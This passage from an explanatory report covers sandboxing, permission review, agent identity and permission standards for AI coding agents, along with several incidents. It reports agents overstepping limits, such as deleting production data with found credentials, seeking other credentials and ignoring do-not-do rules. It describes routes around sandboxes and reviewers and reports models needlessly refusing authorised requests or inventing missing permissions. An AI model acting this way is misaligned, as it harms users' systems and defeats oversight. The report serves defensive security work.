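Some tests need a database, but most database software doesn't use the proxy, so it can't connect from inside Claude Code's sandbox even to an approved destination. Docker, which many developers use to run test databases, doesn't work in the sandbox. When a command fails because of limits like these, Claude may retry it outside the sandbox, with the developer's full access.

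In manual mode, Claude Code asks the developer before retrying a command outside the sandbox. But if the developer has already made a rule that always allows the command, that rule also approves the retry and no prompt appears. A developer who wrote such a rule to avoid prompts about running tests has therefore also allowed the tests to run outside the sandbox, probably without realising it. A strict setting turns these retries off, but some commands then fail.

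### Why file and network limits need each other

Anthropic introduced the sandbox in October 2025. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* says the sandbox must restrict both files and network access. With only file restrictions, a misled agent could send out anything it could read. With only network restrictions, it could change a file that another program later runs with full access, such as a shell startup file, whose commands run whenever the developer opens a terminal. Any commands the agent added there would run outside the sandbox and could use the network freely.

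Both products therefore make some files read-only even inside the project folder. Claude Code protects its own settings, shell startup files, editor settings and, in git's folder, the configuration and the scripts that git runs automatically. The agent can still write to other parts of git's folder, which it needs to do to commit its changes. Codex protects its own settings and all of git's folder, so even an ordinary commit presumably needs approval.

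A list of protected files can't cover the code the agent is asked to write, and a developer or build server may later run that code outside the sandbox. The main protection at that point is code review, and OpenAI advises developers to treat the agent's suggestions like any other pull request.

Exemptions have a similar weakness. Claude Code lets developers name commands that always run outside the sandbox, which is one way to make Docker work. If such a command takes its instructions from a file in the project, the agent can edit that file and change what runs outside the sandbox, which may be more access than the developer intended.

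### Keeping credentials outside the sandbox

The agent that deleted PocketOS's production volume used a token it found in an unrelated file. Claude Code's sandbox wouldn't have hidden that file by default, because Anthropic supplies no built-in list of credentials to protect and developers have to name each one. The network limit might not have helped either, because a team that hosts its systems on Railway would probably have approved connections to it.

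The simplest protection is to block commands from reading the credential, but then a package manager can't log in to a company's private registry. Claude Code also offers masking, which gives the command a placeholder instead of the real token. The proxy swaps in the real token when the command sends a request containing the placeholder to an approved destination. A malicious script can copy the placeholder, but it's useless anywhere else.

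Masking takes some care to set up. The proxy has to decrypt the traffic to make the swap, and that feature is still experimental. On a Mac, masking a credential file blocks access to it, so programs that need the file stop working. A developer can mask only the secret part of a file by describing what it looks like, but if the description matches nothing, commands can read the real file by default.

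Anthropic and OpenAI have more control over the versions that run on their own servers. In Claude Code on the web, git logs in to a proxy with a limited credential. The proxy checks the request, including whether the agent is pushing to the branch the developer chose, and only then attaches the real GitHub token. The cloud version of Codex makes secrets available while it installs a project's software, and removes them before the agent starts. This is easier to get right than a proxy, but the agent can't run tests that need those secrets.

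Masking a token keeps it from leaking but doesn't stop the agent from using it. If PocketOS had masked its Railway token, the proxy would have attached the real one to the deletion request, and the volume would still have been deleted. Anthropic's git proxy is better because it also checks what the agent does with the credential, which is possible because Anthropic knows what an acceptable push looks like. For every other service, someone would have to write a similar check, or the service would have to offer narrower tokens, ideally ones that expire quickly.

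### What people do with permission prompts

A sandbox lets the agent ask for permission less often. Anthropic reported in October 2025 that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in the company's own use.

Fewer prompts should help with approval fatigue, the tendency to stop reading requests after approving many of them. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93% of prompts. By August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97%. Wang and colleagues compare this to browser security warnings, which users click through without reading more than 90% of the time.

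The approval rate alone doesn't show that anyone is being careless, because most commands are harmless and a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them. OpenAI's automated reviewer approves about 99%. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work, which is more informative, although they may do so because they want something different rather than because the plan is dangerous.

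Anthropic has better evidence from an experiment with 1,053 professional testers, hired through a research company. The testers knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Once in each session, Anthropic replaced the text of a permission prompt with an obviously dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

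People might take more care with their own projects, where they have something to lose. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it wanted to show that its automated alternative was better. But even if real developers were three times as careful, they would still approve most of the dangerous commands. The decline over a session suggests that the sandbox's 84% reduction in prompts makes each remaining one more likely to get attention, though 17% is a poor starting point.

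Many users avoid the prompts altogether:

- By June 2026, 43% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had a rule that always allowed a general-purpose interpreter such as Python. Such a rule allows practically anything, because Python can run any program the agent writes.
- A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts entirely.
- OpenAI found the same habit among its own staff. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, mention one person whose settings always allowed Codex to start another copy of itself with no sandbox and no approvals.

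### Letting a model review the actions

Both companies now offer a second model as the reviewer. OpenAI released Auto-review for Codex in April. Anthropic made its equivalent, auto mode, the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August. In October, it announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its other apps. As recently as April, Wang and colleagues wrote that no deployed system trusted a language model alone to decide whether an action was safe.

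Auto-review checks only requests to cross the sandbox boundary. In a typical example from OpenAI's internal use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and rejected seven. After those rejections, Codex found a safer way to continue in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. Without Auto-review, Codex would have interrupted a user for all 720.

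Claude Code's auto mode lets the agent read files and edit the project without review, and sends most other actions to a classifier. The classifier's quick first check errs on the side of blocking, and a slower second check reconsiders anything the first flags. In an early test on 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's staff, the second check reduced false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4%. But with it, the classifier missed 17% of the actions Claude should not have taken, up from 6.6%.

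The two reviewers also see different information. Anthropic's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or anything it has read. The agent therefore can't persuade it to approve something, and an instruction injected into a web page never reaches it. But the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the name of a job it's about to cancel or made it up. OpenAI's reviewer does see what the tools returned, according to *Auto-review*. This gives it more to go on, but also exposes it to text that an attacker may have written. Anthropic tried including tool results and found that its classifier got worse at spotting overreach.

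The companies have published these miss rates:

| Reviewer | Test | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code auto mode, early 2026 | 52 real cases in which Claude did more than the user wanted | 17% |
| Claude Code auto mode, early 2026 | 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | 5.7% |
| Claude Code auto mode, August 2026 | The commands shown to the 1,053 testers | 11% |
| Claude Code auto mode, August 2026 | Artificial attacks by the safety company Apollo Research | 7% |
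| Codex Auto-review, April 2026 | Artificial cases of overreach | 9.7% |
| Codex Auto-review, April 2026 | Artificial injections that run outside code, steal secrets or upload data | 0.7% |

The tests differ too much to rank the two products. The 17% figure is closest to everyday use, but it comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. OpenAI's 0.7% covers its three most serious kinds of injection. When destructive deletions and data tampering are included, the reviewer misses 9.8%, though Trębacz and colleagues say most of those cases weren't serious enough to block.

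In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" hasn't asked the agent to overwrite the branch's history. Similarly, Replit's agent and the gym agent did something harmful in pursuit of a goal their users really had.

An outside test of an early version of auto mode produced a much worse result. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review* reports an 81% miss rate across 128 deliberately ambiguous system-administration scenarios. Many of the risky changes were made through file edits, which the classifier doesn't check. The result is weak evidence about ordinary coding, but it suggests that auto mode is a poor fit for projects where editing a file changes a live system.

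Auto mode still did far better than the testers. It blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, including 800 that a tester had approved. The testers caught only six of the 116 it let through, so if they had reviewed everything auto mode allowed, 110 dangerous commands would still have run. For routine work, having a tired person check after the classifier adds almost nothing. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems, which makes sense if such requests are rare enough for somebody to read them.

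Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because people who choose manual approval may be doing riskier work.

Anthropic commissioned the testing company Trajectory Labs to make 720 prompt injection attempts against each model. None succeeded against Claude Code in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against Codex with Auto-review, running GPT-5.6 Sol. Without a reviewer, the success rates were 0.09% on average for Claude's models and 19.03% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so most of Claude's advantage came from the models. OpenAI had released a newer version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results.

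A blocked agent can try something else. If a reviewer had an 11% chance of missing each dangerous action, independent of the others, an agent that tried three would get at least one through about 30% of the time. After three rejections in a row, Codex therefore ends the agent's turn, and Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

OpenAI's guide for security managers says a reviewing model should never be the only protection against something that must not happen automatically. Auto-review follows this advice fairly well, because the sandbox still limits everything the reviewer doesn't check. Claude Code's defaults follow it less well, because auto mode is on and the sandbox is off, so a dangerous command that the classifier misses runs with access to everything the developer can reach.

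### What the sandbox doesn't contain

Even with both protections on, data can leave through an approved destination. A developer who approves GitHub so that the agent can download a library also gives it access to a site where anyone can publish text. The private data in Invariant Labs' demonstration leaked this way. Claude Code's proxy normally allows or blocks traffic by the destination's name and doesn't look inside encrypted traffic, so it can't distinguish a download from a leak. Anthropic warns that a program in the sandbox may also be able to use an approved name to reach a different site.

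OpenAI lets its own staff's agents reach a short list of expected sites, requires approval for unfamiliar ones, and blocks at least one popular site for sharing text (OpenAI, 2026). Most companies that write software can't block GitHub, however. Web searches return only stored copies of pages, and OpenAI keeps the agents' login credentials in the operating system's protected store. It also logs what the agents were asked to do and which connections the proxy refused, so that its security team can investigate anything odd.

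Much of Claude Code also runs outside its sandbox, which covers only shell commands and whatever they start. The tools that Claude uses to edit files and fetch web pages follow separate permission rules, so the agent may still be able to fetch pages from a site that a team has blocked for shell commands. MCP servers on the developer's machine run with the developer's full access.

The sandbox also depends on services that have more access than the commands inside it. The proxy can reach the whole internet, so a mistake in it could undo the network limit. If the developer lets commands talk to Docker's background service, those commands effectively control the whole computer, because the service does. Every such service is therefore part of the boundary on what an agent can reach. *Subjects, Not Authors* (Lee and Lee, 2026) cites the July 2026 incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging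 Face, in which agents in a restricted test environment reached outside systems, so the enforceable boundary differed from the one OpenAI had intended.

Anthropic suggests running all of Claude Code in a container or virtual machine when the built-in sandbox covers too little. The same limits then apply to its file tools and MCP servers, much as they do when OpenClaw runs on a dedicated machine. OpenAI supplies an example container with a firewall for Codex, but warns that if developers turn off Codex's own sandbox inside it, a malicious project can steal anything in the container, including Codex's login credentials.

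## Salesloft Drift and the proposals for agent identity

An attacker who steals an agent's credentials doesn't need to mislead the agent. In August 2025, attackers stole access tokens from Drift, an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites, and used them to copy data from the systems those companies had connected to it. The connected systems accepted the tokens because they were genuine. The attackers didn't use prompt injection or need to chat with Drift.

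Drift belongs to Salesloft, which makes software for sales teams. The attackers' main target was Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in Google's advisory *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the Salesforce thefts began by 8 August and continued until at least 18 August. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. The Hacker News later reported that 22 companies had confirmed by early September that they were affected.

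### What the tokens opened

The break-in started months earlier. Salesloft said in updates on its *Trust Center* that an intruder had access to its GitHub account from March to June 2025, downloaded code from several repositories and added a guest user. The intruder then got into Drift's Amazon cloud environment and took customers' OAuth tokens. OAuth is a widely used standard for giving an app limited access to an account without sharing the password. Drift stored the tokens created when customers used OAuth to connect it to other services.

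CyberScoop noted in September that Salesloft had not explained how the intruder got into the GitHub account. Salesloft's summary of the finished investigation doesn't explain it either.

The attackers exported records of accounts, users, sales opportunities and support cases from Salesforce. Larsen and colleagues think the attackers mainly wanted credentials, because they searched the exported data for passwords, Amazon cloud keys and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Support cases are likely to contain credentials, since customers sometimes paste in a password or key when they ask for help. The attackers used other stolen tokens to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts whose owners had connected them to Drift.

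What each company lost depended on what it had connected:

- Sophos (2025) used Drift but had never connected it directly to Salesforce, which greatly reduced the risk to its customers' data. Its Secureworks business had shut down its own Drift connections in April.
- Elastic found no effect on its Salesforce data, but the attackers could have read one email account.
- Zscaler and Palo Alto Networks, two security companies, lost business contact details and information from support cases, according to RH-ISAC's *Salesloft Drift AI Abused for Further Attacks on Salesforce Environments*.

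There were so many victims because Drift held the tokens of every organisation linked to it in one place. Google analyst Tyler McLellan, quoted in Enterprise Security Tech's *Google Warns of Massive Salesforce Data Heist via Salesloft Drift Integration*, said that one token stolen from Salesloft gave access to any of those tokens.

The tokens also worked from any internet address. Drift's traffic comes from a known set of addresses, so Salesloft told customers to treat any successful login with a Drift token from outside that set as suspect. Some of the attackers' connections came through Tor, a network that hides a user's location. A rule accepting Drift's tokens only from Drift's addresses would have blocked those connections, though an intruder who had already been inside Drift's cloud environment might have managed to send requests from there.

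### How the access ended

On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active Salesforce tokens. These included refresh tokens, which an app uses to get a new access token when the old one expires. Krebs on Security (2025) points out that Salesloft's alert that day asked customers to reconnect Drift but did not mention the token theft. Google made the thefts public on 26 August.

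Two days later, Google confirmed that the attackers had also used tokens for Drift's email connection on 9 August. It revoked those tokens and switched off the connection. The email tokens had apparently stayed valid for about a week after Salesloft cut off the Salesforce tokens.

Salesloft took Drift offline on 5 September and brought it back on 16 September. It invalidated all the affected OAuth tokens at once by replacing its own central keys. But some customers had connected Drift to other services with API keys, which are long-lived passwords for programs. Salesloft couldn't cancel those, so each customer had to cancel its own keys in the connected service.

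### Three ways to log an agent in

Google advised customers to check their Salesforce logs for unusual activity by the "Drift connection user". Many agents don't have their own name in logs, but Drift did, so investigators could separate its activity from employees' activity.

One of the examples in OpenAI's guide for security managers shows why this is a problem. A developer, here called Maria, asks a coding agent to fix a bug in a parser, the part of a program that interprets its input. The agent may read the code in a private repository, run approved tests and propose a fix as a draft pull request. It may not merge the fix into the product. Suppose Maria's team finds one morning that somebody merged it overnight:

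| How the agent logs in | What the log shows | What the team still can't tell | How to cut the agent off |
|---|---|---|---|
| With Maria's login | Maria merged the fix | Whether Maria or the agent did it | Lock Maria out as well |
| With a service account that several agents share | The service account merged the fix | Which agent did it, and who asked | Interrupt every job that uses the account |
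| With its own identity and authority delegated by Maria | This agent merged the fix, acting for Maria on this task | What the agent had read that led it to merge | Revoke this agent's access, or only this task's |

A shared account also tends to collect permissions, because it needs enough for every job that uses it.

The same problem arises again when one agent starts others. At a July 2026 meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, Karthik Rampalli described sub-agents that use the credentials of the agent coordinating them. Every request then seems to outside services to come from the coordinator. Others at the meeting thought existing techniques could prevent this, such as tying each credential to a secret key that only one program holds.

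The IETF draft *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) lists the minimum a log has to contain, including the agent, the user it acts for, the resource, the requested action, the decision and a number that links related events. A company can use these entries to reconstruct who asked for what, but they don't show that a comment in a stranger's code caused the merge. That requires records from the harness, and OpenAI warns that keeping prompts and other content can create privacy obligations.

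### A token for one task

In the third row of the table, Maria delegates only part of her authority, and the agent uses it under its own name. OpenAI and the IETF draft describe roughly the same process:

1. When the agent starts, an identity service checks what software is running and where. It then gives the agent a unique identifier and a credential that expires soon. Engineers call this workload identity, a workload being any running program. A secret key backs the credential, so the agent can prove that the identifier is its own.
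2. Maria logs in and approves the task. The service creates a task token that links Maria, the agent and the permitted purpose. The agent never receives Maria's password.
3. When the agent needs the repository, the harness exchanges the task token for a narrower one. OAuth's token exchange standard, RFC 8693, covers this step. The request can include one token for the user, the `subject_token`, and another for the agent, the `actor_token`.
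4. The repository service checks the new token each time the agent uses it, and refuses anything the token doesn't cover.
5. The token expires shortly afterwards. If something goes wrong earlier, the company can revoke it.

For Maria's task, the new token might contain:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| User (`sub`) | Maria |
| Actor (`act`) | The coding agent |
| Audience (`aud`), the service that should accept the token | The company's repository service |
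| Scope (`scope`) | Read this repository and open draft pull requests in it |
| Expiry (`exp`) | Ten minutes from now |

The actor token is optional in RFC 8693. If the harness leaves it out, the new token may name only Maria, in which case the log entry would again look like the first row of the earlier table. Kasselman and colleagues use a slightly different layout for ordinary access tokens, naming the agent in a field called `client_id`.

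If text in the repository leads the agent to try to merge its own fix, the repository service rejects the merge because the token doesn't cover merging. This works only if the service treats proposing and merging as separate permissions. Railway's tokens, by contrast, limited where PocketOS's agent could act more than they limited what it could do there. If a service offers only one broad write permission, the company has to add its own rule, such as requiring a second person to approve each merge.

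Kasselman and colleagues also forbid giving the model any credentials, so that no prompt can make it reveal them. The harness holds the credentials instead, much like the proxy that masks tokens in Claude Code.

If Maria clicks "allow" in the agent's own window, they don't count that as authorisation by itself. The identity service has to issue a new grant, for example after sending a request to Maria's phone, which the agent doesn't control. This is close to what PocketOS's founder wanted after the deletion. But Kasselman and colleagues admit that the existing protocol for such requests fits poorly when the need for approval comes up in the middle of a task. An agent is most likely to need approval at that point.

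Token exchange could also supply a narrower token to reduce an agent's privileges when it opens a stranger's pull request. The harness must then discard the old token, or the agent will keep its broader privileges.

These measures would have only partly helped Drift's customers. Tying each token to a secret key would have made a copied token useless, unless the attackers had also copied the key or could use it from inside Drift's servers. Short expiry times would have done little, because the attackers also had refresh tokens. Narrower scopes would probably have helped most, since a website chat agent probably didn't need to export a company's support cases in bulk. Even with all these measures, a vendor with access to hundreds of companies' systems would still be an attractive target.

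### Which parts are standards

OpenAI's guide and the IETF draft combine finished standards with proposals that could still change a good deal:

| Work | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| OAuth token exchange (RFC 8693) and resource indicators (RFC 8707) | Published by the IETF in 2020, and not specific to agents |
| MCP's authorisation rules | Current version dated 28 July 2026, and optional |
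| *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* | An IETF working group's draft |
| Rampalli's proposal for recording each hand-over between agents | An individual's draft |
| NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative | A government programme, not a standard |

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* is the most complete attempt to combine the pieces. Its six authors work for identity and security companies, Amazon's cloud business and OpenAI. They argue that an agent is a workload like any other, so existing standards already cover most of what it needs, and they don't propose a new protocol. According to SecureW2's *What Is IETF AIMS?*, the original version appeared in March 2026.

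At the July meeting, several participants supported adopting the draft, including one from OpenAI. One participant objected that it conflated definitions, another asked whether agents and workloads could be kept separate, and a third later doubted that all agents are workloads. An agent that somebody runs on a laptop with a password in a file is a fair example of what the doubters have in mind. The workload identity group has since adopted the draft, and by 9 September the group's own version, draft-ietf-wimse-aims, had replaced Kasselman and colleagues' draft-klrc-aiagent-auth. Adoption means that the group has agreed to work on the text, but the text isn't a standard, and a product can't sensibly claim to comply with it yet.

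MCP's rules are further along, and agents already use the protocol widely. The July 2026 revision requires a client to name the server it wants to use when it requests a token. The server must check that the token was issued for that server. The rules also forbid token passthrough, in which an MCP server forwards the token it received from an agent to another service. With passthrough, a token that leaks from one server may also give access to the next service. Kasselman and colleagues reject passthrough for similar reasons and propose that the server exchange the token for a new one.

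WorkOS (2026), which sells login software, reports that developers still widely omit two of these requirements: naming the server, which clients have had to do since June 2025, and checking the token's audience. Authorisation is also optional in MCP. The previous revision, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2025), covered servers that agents reach over the web. Servers that run on the user's own computer take credentials from their environment instead, so an MCP server on Maria's laptop may use whatever token she has stored there.

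In *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, Tabata (2026) explains that a typical deployment can involve a user, a host application and one or more clients, and can cross several organisations. The audience rule helps by keeping a token for one server from working at another, but it doesn't limit what the token can do at the right server. The GitHub demonstration would have succeeded even with a perfect audience check, because the agent was supposed to use its token at GitHub.

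NIST is at an earlier stage. In January and February 2026 it started an initiative on agent standards, asked the public about agent security and announced listening sessions on barriers to AI adoption, according to the law firm Pillsbury. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* describes meetings and studies of gaps in existing standards, and its stated aims include American dominance in the technology as well as security. The request of 8 January, *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), asked how to measure and improve the security of agents. Riggs and colleagues published a non-binding summary of the answers in May. They found broad agreement that old security principles still apply but need adapting, which fits the IETF group's approach.

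### The invoice behind the payment

A payment service can check every field in a token and still approve something that nobody authorised. OpenAI's invoice agent, with its attempt to renew a subscription, is a good test. Suppose a finance manager has delegated authority to it:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Is the finance manager allowed to pay suppliers? | Yes |
| Is this the agent that the manager authorised? | Yes |
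| Is the token for the payment service? | Yes |
| Is the supplier approved, and the amount under the limit? | Yes |
| Is the token still valid? | Yes |
| Did anyone decide to renew the contract? | The service doesn't ask |

The token's scope covers the payment but says nothing about the contract behind it.

A company can narrow the gap with ordinary code that refuses any payment without a matching purchase order, the same check an employee makes when handling an invoice by hand. The IETF draft also describes transaction tokens, which apply to a single transaction and stop working if someone changes its details, such as the amount. With either measure, a person has to decide to buy something before the agent can pay for it.

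Each has a drawback. Many companies pay small bills without purchase orders, so a person would have to review those. The check also covers only payments. If the agent can use the supplier's website, it could accept a renewal there without paying anything, and the payment service would have no record of it until the bill arrived.

Kasselman and colleagues call the task that a user gives an agent its mission, and expect someone or something to translate the mission into a list of permissions before the agent asks for access. Their draft doesn't specify how to do this. That is reasonable for a document about existing protocols, but the translation is the hardest part. If a model translates "process this month's invoices" into the wrong permissions, the identity service will issue a valid token for them.

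Shi and colleagues propose a different approach, in which permissions vary with how far the system trusts the agent at that moment. They would allow an action only if

*T*<sub>B</sub> × *T*<sub>I</sub> / *R* ≥ *θ*

where *T*<sub>B</sub> is trust in the information the agent is working from, *T*<sub>I</sub> is trust in its plan, *R* is the risk of the action and *θ* is a safety margin. A high ratio lets the agent proceed, a middling one sends the decision to a person, and a low one blocks the action.

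With made-up numbers, suppose both kinds of trust start at 0.9 and sending an email has a risk of 0.3. The ratio is 2.7. If the agent then reads a stranger's message and trust in its information falls to 0.3, the ratio drops to 0.9. With a margin above 1, the agent can no longer send the email without asking, and may not be able to send it at all.

This captures something that fixed scopes miss, but somebody has to supply the numbers. If a model estimates them from text the agent has read, an attacker can try to influence the estimate. The formula also might not catch the renewal, because nobody has misled the invoice agent and a small payment to an approved supplier looks low-risk unless someone has already rated renewals separately.

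### Stopping a task and revoking its token

Suppose the finance manager notices the renewal and presses stop. The agent stops working, but the access it was granted may remain active. If the agent has already started a job in another service and that service received its own token, the job can continue. OpenAI therefore treats stopping a task and revoking its access as separate operations.

Revoking the token alone isn't enough either. It blocks new requests, but it doesn't stop the agent or recall a payment that the bank has accepted. An agent that loses one credential may look for another, as the PocketOS agent did when its own didn't work. So responders need to revoke the token and stop the agent, then check whether anything it started elsewhere is still active.

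How quickly a revocation takes effect depends on how services check tokens. If a token is self-contained, the service verifies the signature and expiry time itself, which is fast, but it can't detect that the token has been revoked unless it receives a separate message. Other tokens are meaningless strings that the service has to look up with the identity service. If it looks them up for every request, revocation takes effect almost immediately, but every request then depends on the identity service being available.

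Kasselman and colleagues recommend short-lived tokens and a system for sending revocation messages, and they require services that receive a message to act on it without undue delay. If a service misses the message, a ten-minute expiry still limits misuse of the token to ten minutes, provided the agent can't renew it.

Revocation couldn't undo the data theft in the Drift breach. By 20 August the attackers had already exported the Salesforce data, including any passwords and keys in it, so Google told customers to find and replace those credentials too.

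### Whether models respect stated permissions

A company might hope to avoid some of this work by telling the model what it may do. Siu, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *SUDOBENCH*, a benchmark of 135 scenario pairs set in a fictional consulting firm.

They first examined the code of OpenClaw and three related agent systems. None of them gives the model a stable identifier for the person making a request, or a list of what that person may do. OpenClaw reserves some tools for its owner, but the model has to judge almost every other request from the text alone.

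Both scenarios in a pair have the same request, document and tool, but differ in one fact that determines whether the agent should act. In one pair, a user asks the agent to read a memo and complete its action items, one of which is to email a client's contact list to a member of staff. The agent should send the email if a verified colleague wrote the memo, and refuse if an unverified outsider did. Other pairs change the user's permissions instead. A model passes a pair only if it gets both scenarios right, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

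Siu and colleagues ran ten models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. These are the averages:

| What the model received | Unauthorised requests refused | Authorised requests completed | Pairs passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither authors nor permissions | 40% | 61% | 5.8% |
| The verified author of each document | 54% | 63% | 20.1% |
| A list of permissions | 83% | 61% | 45.9% |
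| Both | 86% | 63% | 49.3% |
| Both, plus a perfect check that blocks unauthorised actions | 100% | 63% | 63% |

Stating the permissions clearly helps, but even with all the information, the models carried out about one in seven unauthorised requests. They also failed more than a third of the authorised ones, and the extra information barely changed that failure rate.

The models behind these averages differed widely. With both kinds of information, GPT-5.4 and three other models refused at least 98% of unauthorised requests but completed only 33% to 61% of authorised ones. Grok 4.20 completed 79% of authorised requests and refused only 32% of unauthorised ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best balance, passing 64% of pairs.

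In an audit of 500 failures on authorised requests, the model refused in 22% because the material seemed sensitive, without mentioning permissions. In another 12%, its output stated that the user lacked an authorisation, though nothing in its input indicated this.

Some of these failures look worse than they are. The scoring assumes that a verified colleague may assign work through a memo, but many companies would rather have the agent check with its user before emailing a client list. Other failures occurred because the test stopped each run after five turns. Excluding the runs that hit that limit raises the completion rate with full information from 63% to 67%. Siu and colleagues ran the tests in April and May, and several of the models now have newer versions that resist injections much better. This may reduce the unauthorised actions, but not necessarily the needless refusals.

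Siu and colleagues also put false permissions or author labels inside documents. The ten models followed them in only 25 of 300 runs, and six never did. But DeepSeek V3.2 accepted 9 of 15 false permissions. The tests were fixed, with no attacker studying each failure and trying again.

### Enforcing permissions at the resource

If the repository service refuses every merge from the agent's token, including the one in seven that a model with full information might attempt, Maria's company doesn't have to rely on its model to follow the rule against merging. OpenAI recommends putting each limit as close as possible to the effect it controls, with spending limits in the payment system and merge rules in the repository. The limit then still applies if the agent takes an unexpected route or somebody steals its token.

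However, the perfect check in the benchmark is partly hypothetical. In two of the three groups of scenarios, the system only has to look up the user's permissions, which ordinary software can do. In the third, the right answer depends on who wrote the text that prompted the action, and a repository or payment service doesn't receive that information. The check would need a system like CaMeL, which tracks where text came from while the agent works, and most agents don't have one.

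Enforcement also can't make a model do work it refuses to do. If the model won't open a file that Maria is allowed to use, she may give the agent broader access in the hope that it helps, or switch to a tool that the company doesn't control. OpenAI warns about people switching to such tools, and recommends that when a limit blocks a task, the people running the agent should be able to see which limit it was and what would justify an exception.

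## Government and vendor guidance on which tasks to give agents

A company has to decide whether to give an agent a task before it sets up tokens and approvals. The Australian Signals Directorate published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* on 1 May 2026 with two US agencies, CISA and the NSA, and the national cyber security centres of the UK, Canada and New Zealand. The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems.

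OpenAI is more permissive in its August guide for security managers. It also advises starting with narrow access, but would let a company widen that access as evidence accumulates that the limits work.

### Five groups of risk

The agencies sort the risks into five groups and illustrate each with an invented scenario:

| Group | What can go wrong | Scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than its job needs, or someone steals its identity | A procurement agent can reach finance, email and contracts |
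| Design and configuration | The system checks permissions only at start-up, or separates agents poorly | An attacker takes over a support agent's scheduling component, then moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds |
| Behaviour | The agent misreads its goal, takes a harmful shortcut or obeys a malicious request | A patching agent deletes firewall logs because a user asked it to |
| Structure | Errors spread between connected agents and tools | Agents keep handing tasks back and forth until the system runs short of resources, then accept each other's false outputs |
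| Accountability | Nobody can tell which component caused a result | Several agents together approve a wrong payment, and each log holds only part of the story |

The groups overlap considerably. The patching agent could delete the logs only because it had write access across the file system, so that scenario also involves privilege.

### What the agencies recommend

The agencies list more than a hundred recommended practices, in no order of importance. They recommend giving each agent only the permissions its task requires, and issuing credentials for high-impact actions only when the agent needs them. A central policy service should check every request. Agents should not be able to change their own privileges, or delegate them without a recorded grant and an expiry time.

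Each agent should also have its own cryptographic identity. The organisation should keep a registry of approved agents and refuse access to any agent not on it. To segment the system, the agencies would put high-risk agents in separate domains, assign reading and acting to different agents, and prevent agents from writing to the logs.

A person should approve actions where a mistake could do serious harm, such as system resets, outgoing network connections and the deletion of critical records. The people who design or run the system, not the agent, should decide which actions those are. The gym case supports this rule, because the agent apparently found out that a cancellation was irreversible only after making it.

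But approving every outgoing connection would be hard to sustain, because an agent that browses the web can make hundreds. The agencies don't discuss what happens when people stop reading the requests. A company would probably keep a list of permitted destinations and require approval only for the rest.

Some of the other practices look weaker. The agencies suggest having several agents jointly approve actions of moderate importance, but agents that run on the same model may all be misled by the same text. They also recommend explicit "do-not-do" rules, but Replit's agent deleted the database even though Lemkin had given it such a rule. The agencies do pair these rules with limits that an agent can't override.

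Few small companies could do all of this. The advice to stick to low-risk tasks is probably the most useful part for them, because an agent that can't access anything valuable needs fewer safeguards.

### The procurement agent

In the privilege scenario, an agent approves purchases and writes to suppliers. At least one of the six agencies' measures applies at each step of the scenario, though the agencies don't match measures to steps themselves.

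Problems arise when an organisation gives an agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts to reduce friction, and reviews the permissions only at deployment. The main remedy is least privilege, under which an agent that compares invoices with contracts can read the contracts but not edit them. Checking permissions on every request would add little by itself, because an overly broad permission would still allow requests the task doesn't need.

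Other agents then come to trust whatever the procurement agent does. The agencies want agents to authenticate their calls to one another, but that wouldn't help here, because the procurement agent is genuine. Their advice to check critical outputs against several sources would help more. For example, an agent that releases payments could look up a supplier's bank details itself instead of accepting them from the procurement agent.

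Next, an attacker compromises a low-risk tool that the agent uses, perhaps a currency converter, and can then use the agent's access to change contracts and approve payments without setting off an alert. The agencies call this a confused deputy, which is Hardy's term. They recommend a list of approved tools and versions, with regular checks, which might have caught the change to the tool.

Approving a tool once is not enough, because the tool can change afterward. NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), an information sheet on MCP security, describes a demonstration in which researchers connected an agent to a trusted WhatsApp server and a malicious server. The malicious server's instructions were harmless at installation and changed after its second use. The agent then exposed the user's WhatsApp messages.

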